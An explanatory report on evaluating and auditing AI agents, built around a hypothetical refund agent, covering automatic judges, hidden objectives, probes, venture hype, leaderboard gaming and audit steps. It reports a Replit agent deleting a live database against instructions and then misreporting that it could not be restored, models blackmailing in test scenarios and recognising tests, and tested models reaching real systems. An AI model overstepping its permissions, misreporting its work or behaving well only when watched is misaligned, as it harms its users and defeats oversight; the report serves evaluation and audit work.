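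The researchers propose choosing test scenarios according to how often they occur and how much harm they could do. A shop that gives extra weight to fraud should keep that result separate from its estimate of the everyday failure rate, because the weighted figure doesn't show how often the agent fails on an average day. Tests of rare cases also produce small counts. In the researchers' own trial of 24 scenarios, improvements to one agent cut its violation rate from 16.7% to 4.2%, a drop from four violations to one.

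### Automatic judges and simulated customers

Evaluators can use payment records to determine whether the money moved. Because those records do not show whether the agent explained a refusal fairly, evaluators often ask another language model to judge the explanation.

The share of cases on which a judge and a human agree can be very misleading. Suppose a human reviewer approves 90 of 100 refund conversations. A judge that approves everything agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time, without having detected a single bad conversation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

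κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both figures are 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Caban chose the papers to cover different failures, so the share among all papers may be lower. Caban also cites measurements by Bhaskar Gurram on one set of agent tasks, where two human reviewers agreed at a kappa of 0.835. A single language-model judge reached 0.567 against the humans, a panel of three reached 0.432, and a rule that searched the answer for certain words reached 0.049, little better than chance.

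Rerunning a word-matching rule won't reveal its mistakes, because it gives the same result every time. For example, a rule that passes any reply containing "refund" and "$40" will pass "I cannot refund the $40". Someone has to compare the rule's results with the conversations to find such errors.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. To work out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula:

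effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors (φ = 0.391), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 at that correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

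The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but an evaluator needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. Kohli's judges assessed short texts that people often disagree about how to judge, and they might share fewer errors when they look for a wrong payment in a trace. An evaluator can test this by having people mark a sample of the traces and checking how often all the judges miss the same fault.

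Simulated customers introduce another error. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared them with real people on τ-bench's retail tasks, which are close to the refund agent's work. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The gap between simulated and real results was also wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3%) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7%), so a shop could misjudge how well an agent serves some of its customers.

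Caban proposes estimating the quality of a test score by multiplying the quality of the tasks, the simulation and the judging. If these retain 70%, 80% and 75% of what the evaluator wants to measure, the final score would retain at most 42%. Caban presents this as a rough model, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Errors can also offset each other, as when an overly patient simulated customer raises a score that an overly strict judge lowers. Still, a shop should check all three parts, because good judging does not correct for simulated customers who behave unlike real ones.

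### Labels that misdescribe the trace

Some evaluators use programs that search each trace for a type of behaviour and attach a label such as "verified". Adeniji and colleagues tested such labels by giving agents a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. Their program labelled a trace "verified" if the agent repeated a calculation.

The label matched a human reviewer's verdict on 67 of 81 traces. Most traces contained no checking, so chance would have produced much of that agreement, and kappa was only 0.29. Of the 14 disagreements, 12 were traces wrongly labelled as containing checking, for instance because the agent was stuck in a loop. Two other reviewers, who saw no labels, agreed no better with each other. Verification was apparently too vague a concept for people to apply consistently, so a better program alone would not solve the problem.

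The program also missed many corrections. Agents often received a wrong value and used a different one, usually the right one, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the fault. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 260 of the 460 cases where the program could identify which value the model had used. Its final answers were mostly right, so neither the score nor the label showed that it was overriding its tool.

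The agents behaved very differently when they could not work out the value themselves. In the chemistry test, five open models had to look up the energies of molecules. When the lookup returned a wrong value, they used it in 681 of 702 cases. The refund agent is in the same position when it looks up what a customer paid. It might catch its tools' mistakes in an arithmetic test and still refund $400 for a $40 lamp because the order tool misplaced a decimal point. The shop should therefore test it with wrong order records and check how much it refunds.

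### What clean outputs cannot rule out

Even with better tasks and better judges, evaluators would observe only what an agent does. Suppose training rewarded the refund agent for high customer ratings, and it learned to approve doubtful claims from people who threaten a bad review. If it follows the written policy whenever a conversation looks like a test, it will get the same test results as an agent without that habit.

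*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while evaluators mostly offer records of the model's behaviour. It argues that these records cannot put an upper limit on the chance that a hidden objective exists, because a model that conceals one during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had one.

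The argument depends on models being able to recognise tests, and there is some evidence that they can. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked information in scenarios with conflicting goals. The models distinguished tests from real deployment. This does not establish that any agent now on sale behaves well only when tested.

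The strength of the objection depends on how often an agent recognises a test. Suppose a dishonest refund agent breaks the policy whenever it mistakes a test for real work. If it recognises every test, 1,000 clean results don't distinguish it from an honest agent. If it recognises 99% of tests, its chance of producing 1,000 clean results is less than 0.01% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so a clean record is strong evidence of honesty. At 99.9%, the chance is about 37%, and a clean record is weak evidence.

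More realistic tests can therefore help a great deal. The shop could replay real messages with their spelling mistakes, use the same tools and order history as in normal work, and slip test requests into the live queue while an employee holds back the payments. It still would not know how often the agent recognises a test, because an agent can do so without writing anything about it. An agent that misbehaves only in response to one rare phrase could also pass a very realistic test that never includes the phrase.

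Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as good evidence that a model has some capability, or that its bias stays within stated limits. A vendor can likewise use a test to support the narrower claim that its agent followed the refund policy in 980 of 1,000 requests drawn from last year's records, but not the claim that the agent has no hidden preference for customers who threaten it.

Some researchers would limit the harm that any agent can do instead of trying to determine its motives. A runtime monitor that blocks payments above $200 works equally well on honest and dishonest agents. Seth and Sankarapu reply that some laws require information about the model itself, which such controls don't provide. Still, a limit on losses may be what the shop needs most, provided that it also covers losses from many small payments.

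### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement behavioural tests with evidence from a model's internal activity. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish, for example, honest responses from deceptive ones using the numbers the model computes while producing them. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

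Even at those rates, most flags would be false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose that 100 of the refund agent's 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. Reviewing all 1,094 would take the shop far less work than reading every response, but it could not treat a flag as proof of deception. A developer must also train the probe on known examples of deception, so it may miss kinds that those examples did not include.

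Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals clearly did better than a team without them. But that team also lacked access to the data, so the exercise does not show how much the tools contributed.

Seth and Sankarapu propose combining three methods, because any one may mislead. Researchers would use a probe to look for signs of the property, alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, and compare the model before and after safety training. They consider probes and small-scale alterations feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but think the full programme cannot yet be carried out on the largest models under secure conditions. The programme also requires access to the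 model's internals, which a shop that rents its model does not have. Seth and Sankarapu argue that if outside verifiers cannot reproduce such evidence, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

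## How hype and venture funding shape evaluation

A vendor could draw its test tasks at random, report every run and check its automatic judge against people. Whether it does so depends partly on what it would gain. One explanation for weak testing is that the money behind agent companies rewards other things:

- Buyers and investors cannot see directly how reliable an agent is.
- Vendors can produce a demonstration or a headline score quickly and cheaply.
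- Investors often commit money before an agent's failures come to light.
- Money therefore goes to agents that show well, and careful testing costs a vendor time without bringing in more customers or funds.

The second premise is easy to accept, since a vendor can record 20 attempts and publish the best one. The rest of the argument needs evidence, and the available evidence varies considerably in quality.

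### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. His example was used cars, where sellers know which cars are "lemons" (bad ones) and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

Suppose a careful refund agent is worth $100,000 a year to a shop and a careless one $40,000, and half the vendors sell each kind. If the shop cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most $70,000. If thorough testing raises the cost of supplying the careful agent to $80,000, its vendor loses at least $10,000 on every sale and will either stop testing or leave the market. The shop then has only careless agents to choose from, although it would have paid $90,000 for one it knew was careful.

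The careful vendor could stay in business with a supply cost of $60,000, but it would still earn more by skipping the tests, because the shop would pay about the same price either way.

A careful vendor can distinguish itself by offering evidence that careless rivals cannot cheaply copy. For example, it could promise a shop that uses its agent to handle refunds $100 for every refund the agent gets wrong. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a year, the promise costs a vendor with a 1% failure rate $10,000 a year and one with a 5% failure rate $50,000. But the promise has value only if the vendor is still in business when the shop makes a claim, and a young company that depends on venture funding may not be.

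### Agent washing

The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) uses "agent washing" to mean relabelling older products, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real".

Gartner does not explain in its announcement how it reached this number, and refers clients to a longer report. "Thousands" is too vague to calculate a percentage. 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but only 1.6% of 8,000. Since researchers disagree about what an agent is, another analyst could reach a very different count. The estimate is best treated as the expert opinion of a company that sells advice on choosing technology.

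A study of Chinese companies, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), gives much more detail about its method. It looked for quarters in which a company mentioned AI unusually often for its industry while investing unusually little in AI. Six experts, including two former enforcement officers, reviewed 8,000 observations and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). The study labelled 12.4% of its observations, or 10,972, as AI washing. Regulators had confirmed violations in only 1,247, so the rate depends largely on the experts' judgement. Because the study concerns exaggeration in company disclosures, its rate cannot be used to correct Gartner's figure for agents.

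Buyers' reports are more useful for the first premise. In a Gartner survey (2025), 45% of marketing-technology leaders piloting or using agents said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Half of the leaders also said their organisations lacked the necessary technology and data, so vendors may not be to blame for every disappointment. The survey suggests that many buyers could judge an agent only after trying it.

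### The shopping app that people operated

Nate was an app marketed as using AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and prosecutors charged him with fraud.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a venture fund employee tried a purchase on the app before the fund invested, and it appeared to succeed. The employee then asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after the reply.

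The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their orders quickly. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, prosecutors also allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret.

The fund invested another $5.4 million in Nate in 2021, so it had apparently not discovered the problem after a year as a shareholder. Customers could not see it either, because their goods arrived. The fund had asked the right question, but it needed traces to check the answer, since a count of completed purchases would not have shown the problem. Nate raised over $42 million in total. A news report cast doubt on its technology in June 2022, more than two years after the first investments, and the company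 closed in January 2023.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June, Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) described his case as the first over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that defends companies in such cases. In an earlier criminal case, the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day. The SEC had alleged that Kubient advertised impressive results for an AI fraud detector that had analysed no actual data.

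These cases show that false claims about AI can attract money, but not how often this happens, because undiscovered false claims never reach a court. According to Nisli (2026), many could go unnoticed in the United States because regulators do not routinely review the materials that startups show to private investors, so detection often depends on an investor or a whistleblower. Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that federal regulators have become less active, although several states have opened investigations and private lawsuits tend to follow.

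Fraud is an extreme form of hype. Nisli notes that the line between marketing and a material misstatement becomes unclear when a company exaggerates something real.

### What investors respond to

Economists have studied investors' decisions more systematically, though mostly for startups in general.

In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma analysed more than 1,000 short pitch videos that startups submitted to five US accelerators (programmes that invest small sums in young companies) between 2010 and 2019. Software rated the founders' faces, voices and words for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. Startups whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive were 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, about 35% above the usual rate. Yet among funded startups, those with more positive pitches did no better later, and did worse on several measures.

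The researchers accounted for the founders' education and experience, but founders chose how they spoke, so some other difference between startups could explain part of the pattern. To find out why delivery mattered, the researchers asked business students to watch ten pitches, decide whether to invest and estimate each startup's chance of success. The students wrongly expected startups with more positive pitches to succeed more often. The researchers attributed 82% of the effect of delivery to this mistaken belief and the rest to the students' preferences. Professional investors might make this mistake less often.

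Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws ran a randomised experiment with active investors on AngelList, a site that matches startups with investors. They sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 investors and varied which facts about a startup each email contained. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founders but not to information about traction (signs of business progress). The least experienced investors responded to all the types of information.

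This result fits the third premise, but it does not show that investors neglect reliability. Investors respond to an email long before they decide whether to invest. A very young company may also have so little traction that its founders are the best evidence available.

Good writing tools may make pitches even harder to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Evaluators made 4–9% more errors when the writers could use ChatGPT. The researchers describe the quality of a pitch as a sum:

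pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

Evaluators could allow for a boost that was the same for everyone, but if less expert writers receive more, the pitches become more alike and experts are harder to identify. In the experiment, less expert writers gained slightly more on average, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate.

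Demonstrations may lose value in the same way when new tools let every vendor build a polished one, but the experiment covered only written pitches. Evaluators responded sensibly when writers could use ChatGPT, and evaluators' demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks and market research, rose by about 6–9%.

There is less evidence on how quickly investors in AI companies decide. Walker (2026), in *Parts of VC Are in a Clear AI Hype Cycle Right Now*, writes that some investors were agreeing to very high valuations in hours instead of days or weeks. In that time, an investor can watch a demonstration but not run a month-long trial. Walker places the hype in the top 5% of seed rounds (a startup's early fundraising) and finds the middle of the market calmer. Some companies also raise money before outsiders test their agents. Cognition, for example, had raised $21 million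 by the time it launched Devin, well before Answer.AI's programmers counted the agent's failures. But a few cases cannot establish how often this happens.

### Does the AI label bring in money?

In 2019 the venture capital firm MMC examined 2,830 European companies classified as AI startups. According to HEC Paris, a business school, the study found that about 40% made no significant use of AI, and that companies with the label attracted 15–50% more funding than other technology firms. A founder interviewed for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also said investors were more interested in companies labelled as AI. But neither source isolates the effect of the label. AI companies may raise more because they need expensive computers and specialists, or because their products are better.

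Very strong claims can also put investors off. In *Hype*, Rady, Townsend and colleagues (2025) compared the language of nearly 20,000 press releases with the valuations of 302 AI startups in 880 funding rounds. Valuations rose with hype up to a moderate level and fell beyond it. The decline could disappear when the media were covering AI heavily or the company's revenue was growing. Investors apparently compare claims with evidence, but less strictly during a boom. These findings, too, are correlations, so they don't show that adding hype to its press releases would raise a startup's valuation.

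*Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (Sudarmaji, 2026) found no funding advantage for AI startups. Among 2,850 startups, the average latest funding round was $115 million for AI companies and $118 million for the others. However, the data are doubtful. They came from Kaggle, a site where users share datasets. The companies were spread almost evenly over eight stages, from the earliest funding to a stock-market listing, although far more startups raise a first round than ever reach the stock market. The paper also counts 1,156 AI startups in one place but only 924 in its breakdown by stage. The result therefore does little to weaken the case for a funding advantage, though that case was only correlational.

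According to The Agile Brand Guide's *Crunchbase Sector Snapshot*, venture funding for sales, marketing and customer-relationship companies, the refund agent's part of the market, has been about $8 billion a year for three years, below its peak in 2021 and 2022. Most of it now goes to AI companies, particularly those selling agents. The $8 billion includes companies that don't sell agents and excludes fields such as programming, so it is not a total for agents.

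AI companies have therefore gained a larger share of a fairly steady sum in that market. The totals don't show whether investors are following a fashion or backing better products. *Following the Money*, from the investment firm William Blair, considers the general case for agents sound but warns that current valuations assume rapid adoption, which remains uncertain.

### Twenty-seven private entries

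Companies can select their best result on a public leaderboard, much as they can in a demonstration. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same request and asking which is better. It converts the votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

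*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on the Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test several variants and publish the score of only one.

The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change a score. The entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

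*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the Arena's organiser, LMArena, disputes much of this. LMArena argues that the 17-point gap between the two identical entries is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. It says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. LMArena estimates that a company that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

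LMArena is right about the noise, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. If the margins for the identical entries are 95% intervals, picking the better of two would add about 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 would add about 20. More votes would reduce both figures, as LMArena says. Its objection to the paper's larger estimates is also fair, because those came from a simulation whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed variants differ. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

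A company may also find a variant that people really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, and customers gain if the company releases that variant. Willison objected that LMArena had not addressed the main issue in its first replies, which was that companies could publish only their best score. LMArena later planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would help most in the days after a launch, when the score is least settled and publicity is probably greatest.

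Singh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. When 70% of a model's training examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test, compared with 23.5% when none did. The training helped little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment is still good causal evidence that a company can raise a model's score on one test by training for it, without a similar gain elsewhere.

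Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. The dispute supports the claim that companies can select flattering scores. It doesn't show that investors reward those scores with funding, because neither side measured whether a higher rank brings in more customers or investment.

### Investors who ask for usage

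Some investors say that demonstrations no longer impress them. In *From Hype To Outcomes*, a column published by Crunchbase News in March 2026, Kapre writes that "impressive demos have lost much of their signaling power" because agents have become easier to build, and that investors now look for customers who use an agent in real work, measurable gains in productivity and early revenue. If many investors share this view, demonstrations are becoming less effective at attracting funding.

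Kapre heads the investment arm of the data company Snowflake and draws on conversations with eight investors, so the column is informed opinion about a small group. Investors may also fund something different from what they say they want. But the change fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which evaluators wanted evidence that was harder to produce once pitches became easy to produce. Scepticism about agents isn't new. Mathews (2024), in *Why Kleiner Perkins’s Leigh Marie Braswell says AI agents ‘don’t work’*, found investors at a conference still fairly sceptical in December 2024.

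An investor who asks about usage may still not learn about failures. Snowflake's *Startup 2026* quotes Shravan Narayen, one of the eight investors, as saying that businesses have dropped or paused their standard requirements for new products, though he expects the requirements to return. A customer can therefore be using a product before it has passed the customer's normal checks.

Companies can also invent usage. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes charges against two former leaders of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training employees. The company reported $421 million in revenue for 2023, over 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the revenue was fabricated. They say the company signed contracts with sham customers, sent them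 money from investors and lenders, and received it back as payment. They also allege that the leaders misled the company's auditor. Usage is still better evidence than a demonstration if the investor contacts some of the customers, because inventing customers on that scale takes far more work than staging a demonstration.

### Customers who notice, and customers who don't complain

A buyer that renews its contract every year can leave a bad vendor even if it could not recognise one at the start. This limits the comparison with used cars, because most people rarely buy a car and may never see the seller again. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate control of risks. Cancellations on that scale would hurt vendors whose agents looked good only in demonstrations. Gartner's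 figure is a forecast, though, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

How well a vendor's customers punish failure depends on whether they notice it. If the refund agent wrongly rejects a claim, the shopper will probably complain, and the shop will find out within days. If the agent pays someone twice, that person may say nothing. A vendor that wants to keep the shop's business therefore has a stronger reason to prevent wrongful refusals than overpayments, unless the shop checks a sample of payments.

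The claim that investors' preferences lead vendors to test less is the last step of the funding argument and has the weakest support. A direct study would compare how much vendors test when investors ask for failure rates with how much they test when investors ask only for a demonstration. None of the studies of pitches, labels or leaderboards made that comparison. Even a vendor without outside investors might skip careful testing because it is difficult or because its engineers trust their own impressions.

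Venture capital can pay for better testing. LMArena began as a project by UC Berkeley researchers and became a venture-backed company. Contrary Research, which studies startups for a venture capital firm, presents it as part of a move towards community-led checking of AI models. Investors who back such companies expect someone to pay for evaluation, which suggests that testing can bring a return. But if vendors pay, an evaluator or certifier that needs to grow fast may lose business by failing them.

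## What a system audit examines

A shop that does not want to rely on the vendor's demonstrations and scores can commission a system audit of the refund agent. The auditor examines the agent's parts and records as well as its behaviour, so the audit can find a fault that has not yet caused a failure, such as a permission the agent has never used.

Auditors have no settled procedure for agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose seven steps, from an inventory of the agent's tools to a signed report. Qi and colleagues first review the agent's documents, then test the agent in a simulated environment. Suppose an auditor combines the two approaches to examine version 3.2 of the refund agent, which the shop has been trying out on a small share of its customers.

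### Scope and criteria

The auditor and the shop first agree on what the audit will cover and which criteria the agent must meet. Each criterion has to be specific, such as "without an employee's approval, the agent pays no more than $200 in total on one order". Nobody could show that the agent had broken a criterion like "the agent should be careful with money". The words "in total on one order" also make clear that the limit covers the whole order rather than each payment, which the vendor and the shop might otherwise understand differently.

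An audit with a narrow scope can be correct but misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research institute AVERI and others for auditing the leading AI developers, warns that an auditor may examine a company's best-controlled system and miss a riskier one. For example, the refund agent's vendor might give its own support staff a second version that can access the same shop's accounts and has no payment limit. The auditor should either include that version in the audit or list it in the report as excluded.

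### Tools and permissions

The auditor next lists the agent's parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander's inventory covers its tools, its memory, the systems it can change, any agents it passes work to, and the scope of its credentials (the keys and passwords that give it access). The auditor should check the list against the systems that issue the credentials, because the vendor's description may be out of date. For example, a vendor might list an order tool as read-only when the tool's key also allows edits, because a technician widened the access during a data transfer and forgot to narrow it again. If the agent has never edited an order, its demonstrations and benchmark scores would be the same with or without this permission.

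An accident in July 2025 shows how much unused access can matter. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a working system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it not to proceed without human approval.

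The code freeze was evidently only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. An auditor could have found that access before the accident by checking the agent's permissions. Asking the agent what a code freeze meant would probably have produced a correct answer and missed the problem. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it should never have been possible for an agent in development to delete live data. The company's remedies mostly concerned access and recovery. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code.

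The agent's account of the accident was also unreliable. It wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered the data himself. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, wrongly describes the loss as permanent. An auditor investigating such an incident should work from the database's own records.

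### Possible harms

For each permission, the auditor asks what the agent could do with it, who would lose money or privacy, whether anyone would notice, and whether the shop could undo the damage. Employees who handle complaints and fraud can identify harms that an outsider would not think of.

Some harms require two permissions. An agent that can edit orders and pay refunds could change the recorded price of a $40 lamp to $190 and then refund $190. A $200 limit on refunds would not prevent this. The agent might do it without any dishonest aim, for instance to "correct" a price that a customer disputes. A benchmark would reveal the problem only if its designer had thought of this combination and given the agent both permissions.

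### Instructions, code and records

Qi and colleagues review an agent's documents for conflicting goals, vague limits and irreversible actions that need no confirmation, and use what they find to choose the tests. The review also helps to explain failures. If the refund agent pays for a return that arrived three weeks late, the model may have ignored the policy, or the instructions may contain both "follow the policy" and "never lose a customer". A benchmark would record the same failure in either case, but the shop would need a different fix for each.

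The auditor also reads the payment program's code to check that it keeps a total for each order. Without that total, the agent could exceed the shop's limit, even if it never has.

The auditor checks that the agent's records are complete by looking for a matching trace for every payment in the payment service's records. Starting from the traces would miss any payment that has none. If 1% of payments lack a trace because logging stops whenever the agent restarts, a random sample of 50 payments has only about a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The auditor should therefore check every payment, which a simple program can do.

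Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them unnoticed. The agent's own account ranks lowest, and ordinary logs under the provider's control rank only slightly higher. Signed logs with an outside witness are better, because nobody can rewrite an entry later without leaving evidence. Records from protected hardware rank highest, because the hardware also makes it hard to invent an entry.

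A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a system that read 3,413 public web addresses and stopped exactly at its size limit on 74 of them, so its records for those pages may have covered only the beginning. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

### Tests in an isolated copy

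The auditor can now test a copy of the agent that has the same instructions, tools and permissions but handles only imaginary money. The tests should include:

- ordinary requests from the shop's past records
- boundary cases, such as refunds of $199.99, $200 and $200.01, and returns on the last permitted day and the day after
- hostile requests, such as a customer's message that poses as an order from the manager
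- faulty tools, such as a payment service that sends the money but times out before confirming, so that the agent may pay again.

A public benchmark can include all these kinds of test, but its designer does not know this shop's limits or that the shop's order tool can edit prices. The auditor, however, can aim tests at weaknesses found in the documents and code.

When an auditor tests a copy of an agent, the results apply to the live agent only if the two match. The auditor should therefore compare their settings before testing and again before signing the report.

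### Keeping tests contained

A test can cause real harm if it is not properly isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup at an outside testing company had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the testing company knew until the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

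CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reported a fourth such lapse in September. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators. In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make conditions more realistic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. The voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, includes a commitment to ensure that models do not access technical systems in unintended ways.

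A refund agent is much less likely to break into anything than the models in these incidents, which had instructions to attack computers and in some cases ran without their usual safeguards. But a badly isolated copy of the agent could still email real customers or pay them real money. The auditor should give the copy test accounts and keys that do not work on live systems, try to connect to outside systems from it before the first test, and monitor its connections throughout. Anthropic concluded that test environments, including those built by outside companies, increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models.

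### Interviews and rehearsals

Staff interviews can reveal where daily practice differs from written procedures. Suppose the employee who decides on refunds above $200 tells the auditor that about 90 requests arrive in an hour on Mondays, which leaves 40 seconds for each, and that they can keep up only by approving most of them without opening the order. The traces would show only that a human had approved each refund.

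The auditor also asks staff to shut down the test copy without warning and to reverse ten of its refunds. They may find that the stop button ends conversations but lets 15 queued payments go ahead, or that the shop can't recover a refund paid as a gift card once the customer has spent it. A demonstration of successful refunds would test neither procedure. Such a rehearsal would have shown Lemkin that he could restore his database, whatever the agent told him.

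### Grading, retesting and reporting

The auditor grades each finding by how much harm the problem could cause, how easily that could happen, and whether the shop would notice the harm and could reverse it. A finding can be serious even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Finding | Grade | Test after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The order tool can edit prices | Critical | Try to change a price with the agent's key |
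| Queued payments continue after a shutdown | Critical | Shut down the copy with payments waiting |
| The limit applies to each payment, not each order | Major | Request two refunds of $150 on one order |
| 1% of payments have no trace | Major | Restart the copy during a refund and look for the trace |
| Some refusals quote last year's policy | Minor | Repeat the requests and read the replies |

The auditor should also repeat the ordinary requests, because a fix for one fault can cause another. An agent that refuses every doubtful refund will break fewer rules, but it will also turn away honest customers. When Qi and colleagues reduced one agent's violations, they checked that it had not started to refuse legitimate requests. They then applied the same fixes to 13 systems from seven model families. All of them improved, but only two scored perfectly on a set of 100 scenarios, so a fix that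 works for one agent still needs to be tested on others.

The report should state what the auditor examined and left out, and how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. For the refund agent, it might cover version 3.2 with the shop's current permissions, and exclude the vendor's internal version and the inner workings of the rented model. A demonstration has no such list of exclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. The company's board could receive the full report, and outsiders a shortened version that protects sensitive information.

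### How much the auditor can see

Two auditors can follow the same steps and reach conclusions of very different strength if one of them sees much more than the other. In 2024, when outside auditors of leading AI models could mostly see only the models' outputs, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and study the outputs. They can run test sets and try to provoke failures.
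- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which can guide a search for failures.
- White-box access covers the whole model. Auditors can study its internal activity, use its internal calculations to find inputs that cause failures, and retrain it to look for harmful abilities that normally stay hidden.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Auditors can trace a problem to its source and design more useful tests.

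Auditors with only black-box access can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows their questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a partly opposing case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and stresses its advantages. Outputs are direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, auditors can query the system again at any time, and the risk of leaks is lower for the developer. The two positions are compatible, since an audit may need to observe behaviour and also need more than that.

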